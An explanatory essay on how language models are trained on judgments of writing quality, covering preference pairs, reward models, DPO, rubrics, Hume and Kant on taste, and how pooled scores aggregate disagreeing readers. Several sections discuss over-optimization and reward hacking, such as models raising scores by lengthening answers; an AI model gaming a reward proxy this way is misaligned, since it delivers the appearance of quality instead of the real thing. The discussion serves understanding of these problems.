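# Training signal for writing quality, creativity and aesthetic judgment

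## How a model is trained on judgments of writing

A training signal is whatever marks one output of a language model as better than another during training. For code and mathematics, a program can provide the signal by checking whether the code passes its tests or the answer is correct. No program does this for stories, poems or pictures, so developers use judgments instead. They have tried judgments from professional writers and paid members of the public, statistical models of past judgments, other language models, and records of what people buy or rate highly. These sources change a model's output in different ways. People also disagree about what any of them measures, since a judgment may reflect a quality of the story or only that somebody liked it.

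Training works in much the same way whoever judges the writing, so one example request is enough to explain it: "write a short story about the last phone call ever made".

### From predicted text to a recorded choice

Development begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a strong pretrained model. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, plant breeders' rights and the numbering of decades. Given the request for a phone-call story, a model at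 this stage might well produce a second writing exercise and a due date, because that is what follows such requests on web pages.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with imitation, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. For the phone-call request, the answer might be a complete story by a hired writer. Lambert reports that soon after the release of ChatGPT, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples counted as state of the art, and that large sets of model-written examples now work best on most tasks. Imitation is limited for fiction because it trains the model towards the one story in the example and gives no information about whether another story would be better or worse.

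Comparisons supply that information, and they are easier to collect than stories, since most people can pick the better of two stories more easily than they can write a good one. Suppose the model writes two stories for the same request. In story A, 350 words long, a telephone engineer rings the speaking clock to test the line, listens for a while, and switches off the exchange. In story B, 900 words long, an old woman calls her daughter, they reconcile after a quarrel, and the last paragraph explains what the call meant to them both. A reader compares the two and picks B. The request, the chosen story and the rejected story together form a preference pair.

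The pair usually records which answer the reader preferred, but not why or by how much. Our reader may have picked B for the daughter, for the explicit ending, or because it was longer. In its early work, Anthropic asked for ratings on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training. Meta used the strength of the preference in training Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains were diminishing. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be poor.

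### What training does with the pairs

A reward model uses the recorded choices to score stories that nobody has read. Developers usually start with a language model already trained by imitation, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the chosen texts in a large set of pairs tend to score above the rejected ones. The method assumes that the probability of a reader choosing one text over another depends only on the difference between the two texts' scores. After training, a new phone-call story gets a high score if it resembles past winners in whatever features distinguished them from the losers.

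Reinforcement learning then trains the writing model on that score. The model writes a batch of stories, the reward model scores each one, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring stories more probable and those of low-scoring stories less so. The cycle repeats over many batches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT model, set the pattern of imitation, reward model and reinforcement learning that later work follows. It also included a brake, which most systems keep in some form. What training raises is not the bare score but

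score − λ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, and λ sets how much that movement costs. The score belongs to the story as a whole. In the plainest version of the method every token in a winning story gets the same push, the clumsy sentence along with the good one, and only over many stories do the two come apart.

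Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, the training program measures how much the probabilities of the chosen and rejected stories have changed relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. It then adjusts the model to widen the gap between the two changes. If training has doubled the probability of story B, the chosen one, and halved that of story A, the gap is a factor of four. The adjustment is large when the rejected story has gained probability relative to the chosen one, and shrinks as the gap widens in the chosen story's favor. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward model implicitly, because the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability serves as the score. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run than reinforcement learning, and many released models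 have used it. However, it trains only on stories that somebody has already compared. And since only the gap counts, the chosen story can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further.

Both methods need many comparisons, and human ones are expensive; Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. A cheaper substitute is a model judge, a general language model that receives the request, two stories and instructions, and returns a verdict. Its verdicts can fill preference pairs or serve directly as the reward. One influential judging prompt, from the MT-Bench test of chat models, lists creativity as one of six factors, alongside accuracy and level of detail, and instructs the judge to disregard length. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. This matters in training because noise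 tends to average out over many pairs and bias does not.

Developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria with scoring rules. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which dealt with medicine and science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge's marks on these criteria became the reward. The model based the criteria on reference answers, which a request for a story doesn't have. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies the approach to open-ended writing and builds its criteria inductively, as qualitative researchers develop categories from their material. For the phone-call story, a rubric might require that the story contain the call, that it stay under 1,000 words, and that the ending follow from what came before without being predictable. A judge can check the first two almost mechanically. The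 third still requires an opinion, though on a narrower question than which story is better.

### Why a story has no checker

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that rewards a program can check work well for tasks with a known answer, but that most real tasks lack one. Writing may lack one because its quality is inherently subjective, or because quality consists of several requirements that comparison with a single answer cannot separate. The survey concludes that breaking quality into criteria makes it feasible to verify. That seems right for the requirements but much less clear for the subjective part.

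To illustrate this, Lambert asked two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed the results together, and invited his readers to say which was better. A factual question, such as who the president of the United States is, doesn't need a vote. In a second example, the request adds that every sentence must start with the letter g. Code can't judge whether the resulting poem is good, but a few lines can check whether it follows this rule, so developers can automatically build preference pairs from poems that do and poems that don't.

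Checkers are imperfect in mathematics too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that rewarding a correct final answer also rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning. That check is too narrow, and a stricter one could catch the guess. The problem is deeper with fiction because readers' responses are part of what is being judged. A sorting program can be correct whether or not anyone admires it, but a story meant to unsettle people fails as a story, at least in part, if it bores all of them. Philosophers disagree about whether anything besides such responses could make a story good or bad.

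Researchers usually define creativity as novelty together with value, so neither a random string of words nor a competent retelling of a familiar plot qualifies. A story's value depends on how readers judge it. Novelty is harder to capture in preference pairs because it depends on what else exists, and a reader comparing two stories cannot see the others that the model would write for the same request. If one of the two ended with an engineer ringing the speaking clock, and half of the others did too, the reader's preference would not reflect the repetition.

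### Over-optimization, and the example of length

Whatever the source of the judgments, the score is a proxy for the quality that developers want. Over-optimization is training on the score so much that it keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimized model earns higher scores on new requests too, but those scores no longer reflect better writing.

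Raters tend to favour longer answers, so reward models score them higher and training makes a model's answers longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness; *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that they may do so without noticing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove the effect, but acknowledges that people often do want the more detailed answer, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

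Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from training came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open questions, reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230 and raised the reward model's scores. Among answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of that rise in scores remained. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% remained.

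Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. Answers from this version beat those of the imitation-only model 56% of the time, against 58% for the version trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have a length bias of their own. Yet length alone doesn't seem to explain the result. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, barely longer than at the start, while picking the longest of eight answers from the imitation-only model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues guess that the penalty for moving away from the starting model forced the training to find more descriptive answers instead of padding.

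People preferred longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation vanished, and the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of what the reward model had learned from the human choices was therefore a weak preference for length.

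These were small models answering questions, and nothing in the mechanism forces answers to grow. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on requests with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, and the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The validation set had only 81 requests, and the model was trained on that same score, so the run does not show that people would have preferred the shorter answers. It does show that whether answers get longer or shorter depends on what the signal rewards. Training on our reader's choice of B over A would push a model towards 900 words and a closing explanation, while a rubric with a word limit would push it towards shorter answers.

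Developers can slow over-optimization by raising λ or stopping early, and by monitoring a second measure that they do not train on. Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This test catches quirks of one half of the data but would miss a preference for length present in both halves. Wang and colleagues report over-optimization with DPO too, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned approximation.

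### Whose verdict

Whether a score has drifted from quality depends on whose idea of quality it was supposed to follow. The target can be the verdict of trained readers, meaning people with professional or graduate training in writing. It can be the average judgment of representative readers, where a general reader with no literary training counts as much as an editor. Or it can be the taste of the reader being served, so that two people who ask for the phone-call story get different ones.

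The data developers must collect depends on whose judgment the model is meant to learn. To match trained readers, they need a few qualified people and some way to settle disagreements among them. To match the average reader, they need many readers who together resemble the public. To match personal taste, they need a record of who made each choice, which an ordinary preference pair doesn't include.

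In practice, developers often don't state the target. Much of the data comes from paid labellers who are given written instructions, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values. Outsiders can seldom find out because, by his account, no open model as of 2026 had come with both fully public human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. Other data comes from users. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each request and trains on the one the user selects. Each selection expresses one person's taste, but a single model trained on all of them moves towards the average taste of Midjourney's users, which may differ from that of the public or of the person making a request.

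## Philosophical arguments over whether taste has a standard

Trained readers, the general public and an individual user may each prefer a different version of the phone-call story, and a developer can choose whom to follow. If some people judge writing more accurately than others, that choice is partly factual, and the developer could get it wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can judge more accurately when feeling is part of the judgment. The modern argument starts from David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*.

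### Hume's true judges

Hume first gives the case against any standard. An opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside itself, so only one of a thousand conflicting opinions can be true. A sentiment, his word for a feeling such as pleasure or distaste, refers to nothing outside itself, so a thousand readers can all feel differently about one poem without any of them being mistaken. On this view, beauty exists only in the mind of the beholder, and looking for a thing's real beauty makes as little sense as asking whether a food is really sweet or bitter.

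Hume argues against the principle that all tastes are equal. He thinks that anyone who called John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, Milton's equal would sound as foolish as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife. People accept the principle when they compare works of similar merit, but forget it when the gap is wide. Hume wants to hold both that beauty depends on feeling and that some people's feelings deserve more weight than others'.

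To reconcile them, Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume concludes that although beauty belongs to feeling, objects contain qualities that naturally produce the feeling, and some people detect those qualities in small amounts or in mixtures where others miss them. He calls this ability delicacy of taste. He thinks colour works in a similar way. Even if colour exists only in the senses, we call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight the true one, and we don't ask a man with jaundice to judge colours.

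Delicacy is one of five marks of what Hume calls a true judge. Another is practice, with the art in general and with the particular work. A first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" that blurs style and structure, and some florid writing pleases at first but soon palls. A judge must also have compared many works, since someone who hasn't will admire the coarsest painting for its bright colours. Freedom from prejudice requires the judge to forget any friendship or quarrel with the author and read from the position of the author's intended audience. Good sense lets a judge see how the parts fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose. Few people have all five marks, and Hume takes the joint verdict of those who do as the standard of taste.

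Hume says that whether a particular person has the marks of a true judge is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. He also accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault, because they come from temperament or from the customs of an age or country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can rank those preferences. So Hume's standard puts Milton above Ogilby but does not rank Ovid against Horace. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and attributes the authority of the judges' joint verdict to the blameless differences it includes, rather than to their agreement. On that reading, a single score per story would be the wrong way to represent Hume's standard.

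### Is the definition circular?

The best-known objection to Hume's account is that it is circular. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes Peter Kivy's version, from his 1967 paper "Breaking the Circle", in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with Hume's five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. If we can recognise good critics only by their approval of good works, they can't help us identify which works are good.

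Kivy thought that some of the marks of a good critic can be identified without circularity, because a person can show good sense and fairness in matters that have nothing to do with art. For delicacy, he relied on a resemblance that Hume saw between delicate taste and delicate passion, a strong emotional sensitivity to the events of life. Kivy inferred that someone with delicate passion probably has delicate taste too. Windsor doubts this because Hume recommended cultivating taste as a remedy for people who suffer from delicate passion, which would make little sense if they already had delicate taste.

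Windsor's own answer relies on what philosophers call the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London, and we can observe this without first identifying a true judge. Critics can study works that have lasted and derive rough rules about which features please. These rules help identify delicate judges, who notice beauties or blemishes of a known kind that others overlook. Windsor imagines two people arguing over Caravaggio in the National Gallery in London. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large, and the other, who had missed it, accepts that it is a flaw. If this keeps happening all afternoon, the second visitor has reason to trust the first one's eye over his own.

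In the wine story, the key proves that the barrel contained leather and iron, but not that they made the wine worse. The rules fill that gap by drawing on experience of what has pleased people. Windsor concedes that this experience gives only defeasible reasons, since an oversized hand might not be a fault in a cubist painting.

This seems to remove the logical circle, but the test of time has other problems. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and regained his standing only in the early twentieth, largely because of the critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that a work needs only lasting and general approval, whoever prompted it. But if critics and schools decide which works stay in view, later approval isn't fully independent of them. One of Hume's own examples is also awkward for the test. He thought it as absurd to call Bunyan the equal of Addison as to call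 Ogilby the equal of Milton, but many critics today would rank Bunyan above Addison.

The test of time cannot be applied to a new story, so Hume's method leaves only judges who proved their judgment on older work. Their skill at recognizing familiar kinds of beauty may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

Kivy raised the further problem that saying someone has good sense praises him as well as describes him, so Hume may only have moved the value judgment back a step. Windsor answers that we can check good sense against facts, but he finds it harder to say why these five marks, and no others, make a good critic. Hume says everyone agrees that they do, but Windsor offers exceptions. Intoxicated people may be best at appreciating certain dance music, and Clement Greenberg, a renowned critic of painting, avoided practising with a picture before he reached a verdict. Windsor would replace the single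 standard with many "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own principles and its own marks of a good critic, including a liking for that kind of work.

The philosopher Stephanie Ross has proposed something close to this last condition, that critics should assess only the types of work that can interest them. A reviewer for PopMatters objected that nearly all critics already do this and still disagree. That objection is stronger against anyone hoping for unanimity than against Windsor, who needs only enough agreement within each world to tell better from worse.

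### Why follow the judges?

Suppose we could identify the true judges, and they preferred story A, about the engineer, to story B, about the mother and daughter. A reader who enjoys B more might accept all this and still ask why it should matter to her. In a 2002 paper, Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard.

Levinson's argument begins with masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time (summarised in Riggle (2013), *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*). Ideal critics, the modern name for Hume's true judges, are people able to appreciate those works fully. On this view, an artwork's value lies in its capacity to give such people experiences that are rewarding in themselves. So when an ideal critic prefers one work to another and a reader doesn't, the reader has evidence that the critic's choice offers a reward she isn't yet getting, and a reason to develop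 her taste until she can get it.

This gives her a reason only if the experience would be better for her in particular, and worth what she gives up to have it. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, doubts that people can usually know whether it would be better for them. Refining one's taste changes one's character, and appreciation draws on one's own life story, so a reader probably can't predict what a perfected version of herself would enjoy. Even if Levinson's claim is true, it may give her little guidance about this story.

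Levinson himself worried that ideal critics would all have the same preferences, so people would lose their distinct tastes as they approached the ideal. He replied that ideal critics would have reached the ideal by different paths, could choose differently among works of equal value, and would experience the same works differently. Riggle finds none of these replies sufficient. A person's history may cause her preferences, for example, but it isn't one of them. Yet he also questions the worry. Someone may have practical reasons to hold a false belief, but truth is still the aim of belief. Similarly, the value of being different might be a reason to stop short of perfect taste without showing that ideal critics lack it.

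Even a reader who trusts the critics may think it wrong to simply adopt their verdict. We ordinarily expect people to look at a painting before they call it beautiful, though we let them repeat a chemist's word on the boiling point of ether. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), explains this by comparing appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but they often play for the sake of playing. Similarly, readers try to judge a work correctly, but most of the value lies in the effort of interpreting and exploring it, which they skip if they copy a critic's conclusion. On this account, judgments can be correct, but readers should still reach their own. This is relevant to how a person should appreciate a story, but much less to how a developer should decide which stories a model learns to write, because readers can still judge the model's output for themselves.

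### Kant's demand, and a test of whether people make it

Hume's standard rests on what has pleased people. Immanuel Kant went further in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He argued that a person who calls canary wine agreeable speaks only for himself, but a person who calls something beautiful demands that everyone agree and finds fault with the taste of those who don't. This demand isn't a prediction based on how often others have agreed with him before, and he can't prove he is right, because only his own pleasure tells him that the thing is beautiful. Kant denied that beauty is a property of things, but he thought the demand legitimate because the pleasure comes from the free play of mental faculties that all people share, not from private appetites. If Kant is right, a vote can't settle a dispute about beauty, because a person can be entitled to demand agreement that he doesn't get.

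Many later philosophers have assumed that ordinary people make this demand and have asked how it could be justified. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, tested the assumption on 2,392 people in 19 countries. They asked people to describe something they found very beautiful and to imagine meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that just one of the two was correct, while 41% said that both were, and 52% said that neither was and that talk of correctness made no sense here. The share choosing the first answer ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia, and it was the least popular answer in every region. People who chose it were less sure of themselves.

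The wording may have encouraged this result, because "I find it beautiful" sounds like a report about oneself. In a follow-up with 214 Americans, Cova and colleagues compared a dispute about a painting with a dispute about whether a distant tower was round. Of the participants, 70% said only one person was correct about the tower, compared with 13% for the painting. When a separate group of 103 people read "This painting is beautiful" instead, the figure for the painting rose to 23%, so most people still rejected the claim that Kant attributed to them. Philosophers who specialise in aesthetics are more inclined than other philosophers to call aesthetic value objective, and Cova and colleagues suggest that these philosophers may have mistaken their own attitude for common sense.

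In *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, Contesi, Terrone and colleagues reply that the survey recorded what people say about taste, whereas the puzzle comes from what they do. People say there is no disputing about taste, yet they dispute about it, follow critics they trust, and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Contesi and colleagues compare them to employers who sincerely reject racism but still pass over applicants with Black-sounding names. Cova and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply and offered another explanation for the behaviour. When two people argue about a film, each may simply be trying to change how the other feels by pointing out things to notice.

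The survey weakens any argument for a standard that appeals to what everybody believes. It barely affects Hume's example, because no participant had to compare writers like Milton and Ogilby. Hume could also be right that judges differ because some notice more, even if most people deny that taste can be correct.

### Disagreement without error, and taste as a mark of class

The 41% who said that both people were correct described what philosophers call faultless disagreement, in which two people contradict each other and neither is mistaken. This is hard to explain. If "this story is good" only means "I like this story", a reader who says it and a reader who denies it don't disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one is hungry and the other isn't. If the sentence is true or false for everyone, one of them must be wrong. Relativists argue that one reader accepts the same claim the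 other rejects, but that the claim is true or false only relative to a person's taste, so each reader can be right by his or her own.

Relativism is plausible for a preference between Ovid and Horace, but less so for one between Ogilby and Milton, because the relativist has to say that preferring Ogilby is different and not worse. One reply is that when we criticise somebody's taste, we are really criticising the traits it reveals. Cova and colleagues suggest that people call a taste good when it reveals traits they admire, such as intelligence, and bad when it reveals traits they dislike. Enjoying racist jokes, for example, counts as bad taste even among people who find the jokes funny.

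Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist, developed this idea most fully in *Distinction* (1979). Drawing on surveys from the 1960s, he found that preferences in music, painting and food varied with education and social origin. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mostly to highly educated listeners, and *The Blue Danube* to the working class. He argued that families and schools teach the more prestigious tastes, and that people then forget the teaching and treat their taste as a natural gift that sets them apart from others. Hume's essay gives him some support. The practice and comparison that Hume requires of a good critic take leisure and money, and his example of an unqualified viewer, who admires a coarse painting, is "a peasant or Indian".

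A taste learned through schooling isn't necessarily mistaken, since people also learn to read a musical score at school. But Bourdieu's argument does undermine the inference that trained judges are right because they agree, since shared training would produce agreement whether or not they were detecting anything. Telling the two cases apart would require a check that doesn't depend on the judges having learned to say the same things, such as the key in the barrel in Hume's story.

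### From reader response to representative readers

If readers' responses make a story good or bad, it may seem that a developer needs no expert at all. The argument has three premises:

1. A story's quality consists in how readers respond to it.
2. No reader's response counts for more than another's.
3. A representative sample of readers, asked fairly, shows how readers respond.

On this argument, the sample's verdict settles the story's quality, and there is no further truth that could make it wrong. The argument is attractive because it replaces a search for mysterious expertise with an ordinary polling problem.

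Some philosophers reject the premise that a work's quality consists in how people respond to it. They hold that beauty is a real property of the work, and point out that people argue about it as if it were. Even if the premise is true, it leaves open which response matters. Readers shown two stories together may choose the comforting one, yet think about the other for weeks. A ghost story might succeed by frightening people who would rather not have been frightened. A preference pair records only the reader's choice, which is one of several responses.

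The premise that all readers count equally doesn't follow from the one before it. Hume accepts that beauty depends on feeling but denies that every feeling has equal authority. A feeling can rest on a mistake even if it can't be false, as the usual defence of equality holds. A reader who misses that the engineer in story A switches off the exchange has misread the story, and she might well change her mind once a friend points it out. She would then be correcting herself by her own standards, without deferring to someone with better taste. Once readers have noticed the same things, Hume's blameless differences remain, and there equality looks right. Equality can also be defended as fairness, on the ground that a model that serves the public should give each person's taste the same weight. That is a reasonable principle for a public service, but it concerns whom to please and would hold even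 if some readers judged better than others.

A sample of readers can match the population in age, income and region and still not represent how the population reads. Paid readers usually see each story once, quickly, next to one alternative. Hume thought that such conditions produce false results, because a fair trial of a work's beauty needs calm, attention and a suitable time. He would also want the judges to know what else has been written, which they can't learn from a pair of stories. His remark that florid beauty soon palls implies that preferences will shift on rereading, and psychologists have tested similar predictions by showing people good and bad paintings repeatedly.

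Whether a hurried reading is a fair test of a story depends on the story's use. A defender of the sample can argue that it is fair because most stories get one hurried reading, and that seems right for a story meant to pass the time on a train. Judging a book that someone returns to over thirty years would need other conditions, and these could reverse the ranking.

Theories of taste differ on whether a whole public can be permanently wrong about quality. Hume allowed that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, though he thought no nation was ever wrong for long about its favourite epic or tragic author. On Windsor's account, the public misjudged Caravaggio for more than two centuries. If quality consists in how people respond to a work, such errors are possible as long as the public would have responded differently after looking longer or dropping a prejudice.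 On that view, a public can't still be wrong after every such improvement. A realist about beauty can accept that possibility, but an error that no reader could ever detect would not show up in any training signal.

So the argument fails as it stands, but a weaker version holds. Representative readers are enough if the aim is to learn how the public responds now, under the conditions of the test. If quality means how people would respond after noticing what is in the text, rereading it and comparing it with other work, then there is a further truth, though it still consists only of responses. Because the sample at hand could miss that truth, it is a ground truth in the sense that matters for training. Kieran's doubt applies here too, because it is hard to find out how people would respond under conditions they have never been in. There is also no neutral way to decide how much rereading and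 comparison is enough, and different choices might favour different stories.

### Who would count as a good judge

These positions would lead a developer to hire different judges. A follower of Hume would test candidates first, perhaps by spoiling a single passage in an admired old story and seeing who notices, a modest version of the key in the barrel. Those who passed would read each new story more than once, without knowing the author, and the developer would use their joint verdict without trying to settle differences that come from temperament. Levinson would look for people who get the most out of acknowledged masterpieces. Windsor would test judges separately for each genre, so a good judge of sonnets might not be qualified to judge detective fiction.

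Kant's account of a good judge gives recruiters nothing to test for. He thinks a good judge sets aside private appetites and interests and judges as if for everyone, and that a majority against her doesn't prove her wrong. A relativist doesn't need to recruit judges, because each reader is the authority on what is good by their own taste. When one user makes a request, that user should judge the result. Nguyen would also leave the final judgment to the reader, and would value critics more for helping her explore a story than for the scores they give it.

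Bourdieu would warn against presenting any panel of judges as neutral. He would expect a model trained on the choices of writing-programme graduates to learn the taste of people with that education, and would want the developer to record the judges' backgrounds along with their choices. Supporters of the argument from reader response would draw judges at random from the public, but would still have to decide how long the judges read, what they know about other stories, and whether to ask them again a month later.

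## What one pooled score learns when readers disagree

Any group of judges will disagree about some stories, even after reading them carefully, but a reward model gives each story a single score. Developers rarely choose the rule that turns this disagreement into one number, because it comes with the formula that most reward models use to fit scores to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, gives the probability that a reader chooses text x over text y as

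P(x over y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))),

where s(x) and s(y) are the two scores. Only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the formula, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula suits a single reader whose choices are inconsistent. When developers apply it to the pooled choices of many people, they treat differences in taste as one reader's inconsistency. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the pooled choices generally fit no single set of scores, even if each reader follows the formula exactly. The program still returns scores, so we need to know what they mean.

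In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what one pooled score learns when readers disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a reader's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the reader was or which instructions she followed. If readers compare every pair equally often, and the model can give each text any score, the fitted scores rank texts by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this a Borda count. In an election where voters rank the candidates, it gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter places lower.

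The proof is short. At the best fit, no change to any one score can improve the result, and for each text x this condition works out as

average over y of 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))) = the actual win rate of x.

The left side is the win rate that the scores imply, and it rises with s(x), so a text with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO produces the same ranking when texts are ordered by the ratio of their new probability to their old one.

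Real reward models don't reach this ideal because they compute all scores with the same parameters, so changing one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one text below another even when every reader prefers the first.

### Three stories and three groups of readers

Suppose readers compare the engineer's story (A) and the mother and daughter's (B) with a new story (C), in which the engineer phones his daughter before he switches off the exchange. From best to worst, 40% of readers rank them A, C, B, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Each reader always chooses according to their ranking. The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B with 65% of readers. In the same way, C beats B with 65% and A with 60%.

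| Story | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |
| B | 35% | – | 35% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 65% | – | 62.5% |

C gets the highest score, although three readers in four prefer another story. With A's score set at zero, the best fit puts C at about 0.28 and B at −0.48. These scores imply that C beats A 57% of the time, but the true figure is 60%.

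Training then magnifies C's small lead. The InstructGPT objective is the score s minus λ times the distance from the starting model. The ideal result under this objective multiplies each story's starting probability by e^(s/λ) and rescales the total to 1. If the starting model writes the three stories equally often, the trained model writes C 45% of the time when λ is 1 and 94% when λ is 0.1. As λ approaches 0, nearly every reader gets C.

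A magazine with room for one story could reasonably print C, since no reader ranks it last and it beats each of the others head to head. But a model can write a different story for every request, so it doesn't have to settle on one.

The pooled score can also override a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins even though three of the five put blue first, because the other two put blue last.

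Halpern and colleagues say that a Borda count rewards broad acceptance over strong support, and they report the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a numerical example, restated here for texts. A divisive text is rated 10 by 60% of readers and 0 by the rest. A mild text is rated 3 by 90% of readers and 1 by the rest, and everyone rates a dull text 2. The divisive text has the highest average rating, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But its average win rate against the other two is 60%, while the mild text's is 65% because 90% of readers prefer the mild text to the dull one.

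That result depends on how often the dull text appears as a rival. If it is one rival in five, and each of the other two texts is two in five, the divisive text moves ahead by 56% to 54%, counting a text as tied with itself. Shirali and colleagues stress that even unlimited data doesn't remove this dependence. This matters for generated stories because a model may produce many versions of one plot, and every version adds weight to comparisons against that plot. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to texts that have many similar ones around them. To use it, a developer must decide when two texts count as similar, which is hard for two stories with the same plot and very different prose.

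Readers can also exploit a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If three-quarters of A's supporters falsely ranked C last, A would win with 52.5%, against 50% for B and 47.5% for C. If all of them did, B, their least favourite story, would win. Paid labellers have little reason to try this, but people with a stake in the model's output might.

### Choices carry no intensity

In a win rate, each reader's second choice counts half as much as their first. We get C's 62.5% by giving each reader's favourite story 1 point, their second choice 0.5 and their last 0, then averaging C's points across readers.

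Readers with the same rankings may differ in how much they like each story. Suppose everyone rates their favourite 10 and their least favourite 0. If they rate their second choice 9, the average ratings are 9.25 for C, 6.25 for A and 3.5 for B. If they rate it 1, A averages 4.25, B 3.5 and C 3.25. C goes from the highest average to the lowest, though no reader's ranking changes. A developer therefore can't tell from preference pairs whether C is a story that everyone enjoys or one that most people tolerate.

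Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use anonymous choices to rank texts by how much readers like them on average, however many choices it has. Their proof uses only two texts, x and y. In one case, half the readers like x more by 3 points and the other half like y more by 1, so x has the higher average. In the other case, the margins are swapped and y has the higher average. Readers split evenly between x and y in both cases, so their choices can't show which text has the higher average.

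A developer therefore needs more information from each reader. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons by the same person can be enough to recover the mix of tastes in a population, under certain assumptions about how those tastes are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result that requires readers to rank at least three answers.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time each choice takes instead. In their model, evidence for an option accumulates at a rate set by how much the person prefers it, and she chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. Strong preferences produce quick choices, so a suitably weighted average recovers the average preference even if each person chooses only once. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. They tested it on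 simulated data and on choices between rewards received at different times, which take seconds to read. If readers were comparing two stories, much of the recorded time would be reading time, and a fast answer might only mean that the reader skimmed.

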